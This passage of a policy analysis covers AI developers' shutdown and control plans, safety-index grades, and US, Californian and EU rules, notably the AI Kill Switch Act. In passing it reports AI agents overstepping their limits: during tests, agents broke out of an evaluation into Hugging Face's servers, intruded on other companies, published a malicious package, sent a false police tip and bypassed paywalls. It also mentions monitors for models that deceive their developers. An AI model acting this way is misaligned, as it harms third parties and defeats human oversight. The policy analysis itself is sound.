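| OpenAI | No control plan; lists possible safeguards | Describes rollback, restrictions and incident plans | D |
| Google DeepMind | An early sketch without technical details | None shown | D |
| xAI | None found | None shown | F |
| Z.ai | None found | Claims all five elements | F |
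| Meta | None found | No questionnaire returned | F |
| DeepSeek | None found | No questionnaire returned | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None found | No questionnaire returned | F |

The panel graded whole subject areas, so the grades in the last column reflect a company's long-term safety strategy and safety research as well as its emergency brakes. Z.ai's F therefore doesn't mean that the panel disbelieved its answers about rollback.

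To satisfy the indicator on monitoring, a company must publish concrete plans tied to particular levels of capability, methods for testing its controls, and a procedure for investigating a model that may be deceiving its developer. General statements about monitoring don't count. Google DeepMind came closest, with a plan to have an automated monitor read a model's reasoning once the model might be able to undermine human control. The company wrote that more capable models might need further measures, which researchers had yet to develop.

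A standard like this measures disclosure, so a company with excellent secret controls gets the same result as a company with none. This is a limitation because security teams have reasons not to publish everything they do. But the Hugging Face incident gives some support to the strict approach. OpenAI had monitors by then and could truthfully have said so, but they were not running on the evaluations that went wrong. A plan that specified which runs the monitors covered would have given outsiders a chance to spot the gap.

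The questionnaire also asked whether companies had a written policy of telling outside authorities when tests show that a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI and xAI said they had none. Z.ai said it would notify a regulator, and Anthropic said it would notify the US government about any model that needed safeguards at or above the stricter level it calls ASL-3. These answers matter to proposals for government-ordered shutdowns because a government can't order a company to stop a model it doesn't know about.

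### The 2026 edition

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) again put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic kept its overall C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had received a C+ in December.

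Axios reports that the institute found companies weakening key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise of a unilateral pause in February. But the overall grades are a poor guide to whether a company can stop a model. In the 2025 edition they also reflected user privacy and watermarking, among other things, and Meta's rise by two places doesn't show that it can roll back a model faster. Axios published its article on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers, so the grades could not reflect the break-in.

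### Laws that already bind developers

California nearly required AI developers to have a shutdown capability in 2024. Under Senate Bill 1047, a developer planning to train a model with more than $100 million of computing would first have needed the ability to shut it down promptly and fully. The shutdown would have had to stop the training and every copy under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

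California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, does not require developers to be able to shut down their systems. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company whose framework describes a slow or optional brake can comply by having that kind of brake. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

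Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to act more directly. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power applies to models on sale, but does not clearly cover a model that a company has only run internally. A model withdrawn in the EU can also keep running elsewhere.

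The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the law, also covers development. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as withholding or recalling it. The developer still makes the judgment, but the Commission can question it. xAI added a very similar promise to its own framework in June 2026. In its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute urged Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba to sign the code.

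The institute's reviewers gave China credit for its binding rules on incident reporting and its voluntary national standards for managing AI risks. They thought these made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some respects. That may partly explain why Z.ai, which scored poorly on published plans, was the only company to say it would notify a regulator.

The US government had no general power to order a shutdown when it forced Anthropic to act in June 2026. It relied on export controls, which cover only foreign access.

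### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a general power. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write rules for the largest developers. Under those rules a company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

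- stop a system from answering requests
- cut off all its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

In writing the rules, the department would also have to consider asking for gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, giving it less computing power, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill's term for this is a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which resembles O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 proposal in title and content. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

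A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. If the department determined that one had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practical, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would then verify this, for example by inspecting the site.

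The bill lists four kinds of covered incident. One is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other three, which need not involve any harm, are interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, concealment by the system from a monitor or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The department could therefore act before anyone was hurt, but only after one of these incidents had occurred, so a test showing that a model could design a weapon would not be enough.

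Fines under the bill could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system, the minimum for the bill to apply, would take in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower fine could exceed that income. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that the bill would also make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, but the bill's text contains no such provision and instead penalises companies for breaking the bill's own rules.

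The bill requires little of the shutdown mechanism itself. It sets no time limit for a shutdown and does not require companies to test the mechanism. Homeland Security could add both requirements in its rules, but under the bill as written, a company might comply for years without ever trying its mechanism. The institute's questionnaire was more demanding in this respect. Unlike Senate Bill 1047, the bill also does not mention stopping a training run.

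The 15-day reporting period suits an investigation better than an emergency. Hugging Face ended the July attack in about two days, so a company that used the full 15 days would report a similar attack long after it ended. The order would help mainly when a company knew of a continuing problem and refused to stop, or when the government learned of the problem from someone else, such as a victim.

### Whether it would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in

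The bill's drafters evidently had dangers in mind other than the July break-in. The copy on Rep. Ted Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, and the text fits the incident badly. Supporters still often present the bill as an answer to the break-in. Lieu argued in August that Congress had to pass it in 2026 because "advanced closed-weight models are already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

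Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two reasons the bill might not cover the break-in. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models was unreleased.

Neither obstacle is quite decisive. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably ended when the agents left that environment and reached the open internet. However, OpenAI could instead claim the exclusion for "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The unreleased model acted alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

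Sol might fall outside the bill for a different reason. The bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, a model released in 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025, so no company would have to keep a brake on it until at least 2027. That would exempt the newest models, which are usually the most capable. The drafters probably meant a company's large AI systems combined, and Homeland Security could settle the matter, because it has to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year.

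The exclusion for tests is the more serious gap. The agents that attacked Epoch AI's website and entered WorkOS's sales tool in October were also taking part in tests, as was the agent that published Anthropic's malicious package. Researchers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and they would do this less if every success counted as a reportable loss of control. That is a good reason to exempt tests, but the exemption could end when a test affects a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. This limit would protect ordinary research and still cover all four incidents, provided the bill also covered the models and companies involved.

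The bill could do little about open-weight models, because their developers cannot stop copies that others have downloaded. It applies to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or similar means, though it directs the department to consider how a developer makes its weights available. Lieu's remark about "closed-weight" models suggests he has hosted systems in mind.

### Disruption and abuse

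TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that an order could interrupt work at businesses that depend on a model. The suspension of Fable 5 shows how quickly such an interruption could begin and how long it could last.

The bill addresses this only in part. An order must be proportionate, so the department could slow a system or suspend some of its users where that would be enough. The department must consider backups when it writes the rules, but it doesn't have to require them, and users might not learn of an order until the service stops. A firm duty to arrange fallbacks with customers in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed, would make a shutdown less harmful and officials less reluctant to order one.

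Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, raised a broader version of the objection in September while opposing a different bill. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he warned an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. The thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt almost all such products, but might not exempt the very largest, because the bill also covers companies that build a costly model into their own systems and earn $500 million from the result.

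The other worry is that officials would abuse the power. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who supports requiring kill switches, said, "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch." He wants the companies to decide when to use it.

Lieu's bill also leaves the mechanism in the company's hands, so neither an official nor a hacker who broke into the department could switch a model off directly. But the department could compel the company to act, and the bill's vaguest category gives officials wide discretion. FOX 13 reports that during internal testing, one of Anthropic's agents sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and agents also got around online paywalls. The bill probably would not cover these incidents because they happened in tests. But if a customer's agent got around a paywall without being asked to, an official could say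 that it had pursued an unintended goal and was therefore out of control.

A company that thought an order was unjustified would have 48 hours to ask the department that issued it to reconsider. The department would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so the company could lose a week of business before it received a first answer. It could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

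An immediate order makes sense in an emergency, because a dangerous system should not keep running while lawyers argue. The bill's weakness is that it sets no end date for these orders. If they expired after a week or two unless a court renewed them, officials could still act quickly, and a mistaken or malicious order would do less damage. Even without this change, the bill has more safeguards than the export-control letter to Anthropic. Homeland Security would have to consult two other officials and report its reasons to Congress, whereas other agencies had not reviewed the letter.

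Kennedy's alternative avoids government abuse but relies on companies to stop voluntarily. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue despite a correct alarm is evidence against relying on that.

### Whether a kill switch is the right thing to require

FOX 13 reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has endorsed human-controlled switches for halting agents in an emergency, but that Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, called a switch "not enough" and urged continuous automated monitoring. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes Gates as saying on NBC News that AI systems had not reached the stage where they "autonomously grab computers" and nobody can turn them off. He also said the discussion showed how nontechnical some people were.

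He is right that a switch is of little use without monitoring, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. But OpenAI's agents had done the first thing he mentions when they took control of machines at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI. People could still shut them down, but only after searching for every copy. Unlike a requirement to monitor, a requirement to be able to stop a model everywhere at once would address that problem.

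The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, is closer to what Gates wants. According to Giella, it would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to track agents, verify who built them, monitor them in real time and revoke their access. These methods would help with incidents like the one at WorkOS, which could not tell by itself that its intruder was an AI agent. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) calls the results guidelines, so a developer that ignored them might face no penalty.

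Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. WLRN reports that it would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Kill Switch Act requires an incident first and mostly concerns systems on the market, whereas the FRONTIER Act could cover an unreleased model with alarming test results, which is the situation that pause commitments address. Officials would have to judge the danger before any harm occurred, probably using the company's own test results. The bill provides for independent organisations to assess companies' practices, and officials would need that kind of evidence to use the power responsibly.

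In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that is capable enough to dominate humans. The ban would impose a halt with no condition for resuming, which none of the companies has promised.

### Where the bills stand

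None of these bills has become law. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill would require any company selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. Paul objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could add delay. The full Senate did not vote on the proposal, so headlines about the Senate blocking a kill switch refer only to Paul's objection.

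The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu hopes to pass it before the new Congress starts in January. His position has improved because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and his party will control the new House.

The election may help more generally. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. That figure includes people worried about electricity bills or a building site near their homes, so it is weak evidence of support for shutdown powers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an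 advocacy group, told Giella that 81% of voters in the group's own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety.

President Trump is the main obstacle to the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with every member voting the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Both bills have Republican sponsors, which makes an override more plausible than it would be for a purely Democratic bill, but still difficult.

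A dispute about state laws could also hold up the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but no text of a revised bill had appeared a week later. Lieu takes a similar view and is drafting a separate bill on testing and disclosure. If Congress doesn't pass the Kill Switch Act before 3 January, it will lapse and Lieu will have to reintroduce it.
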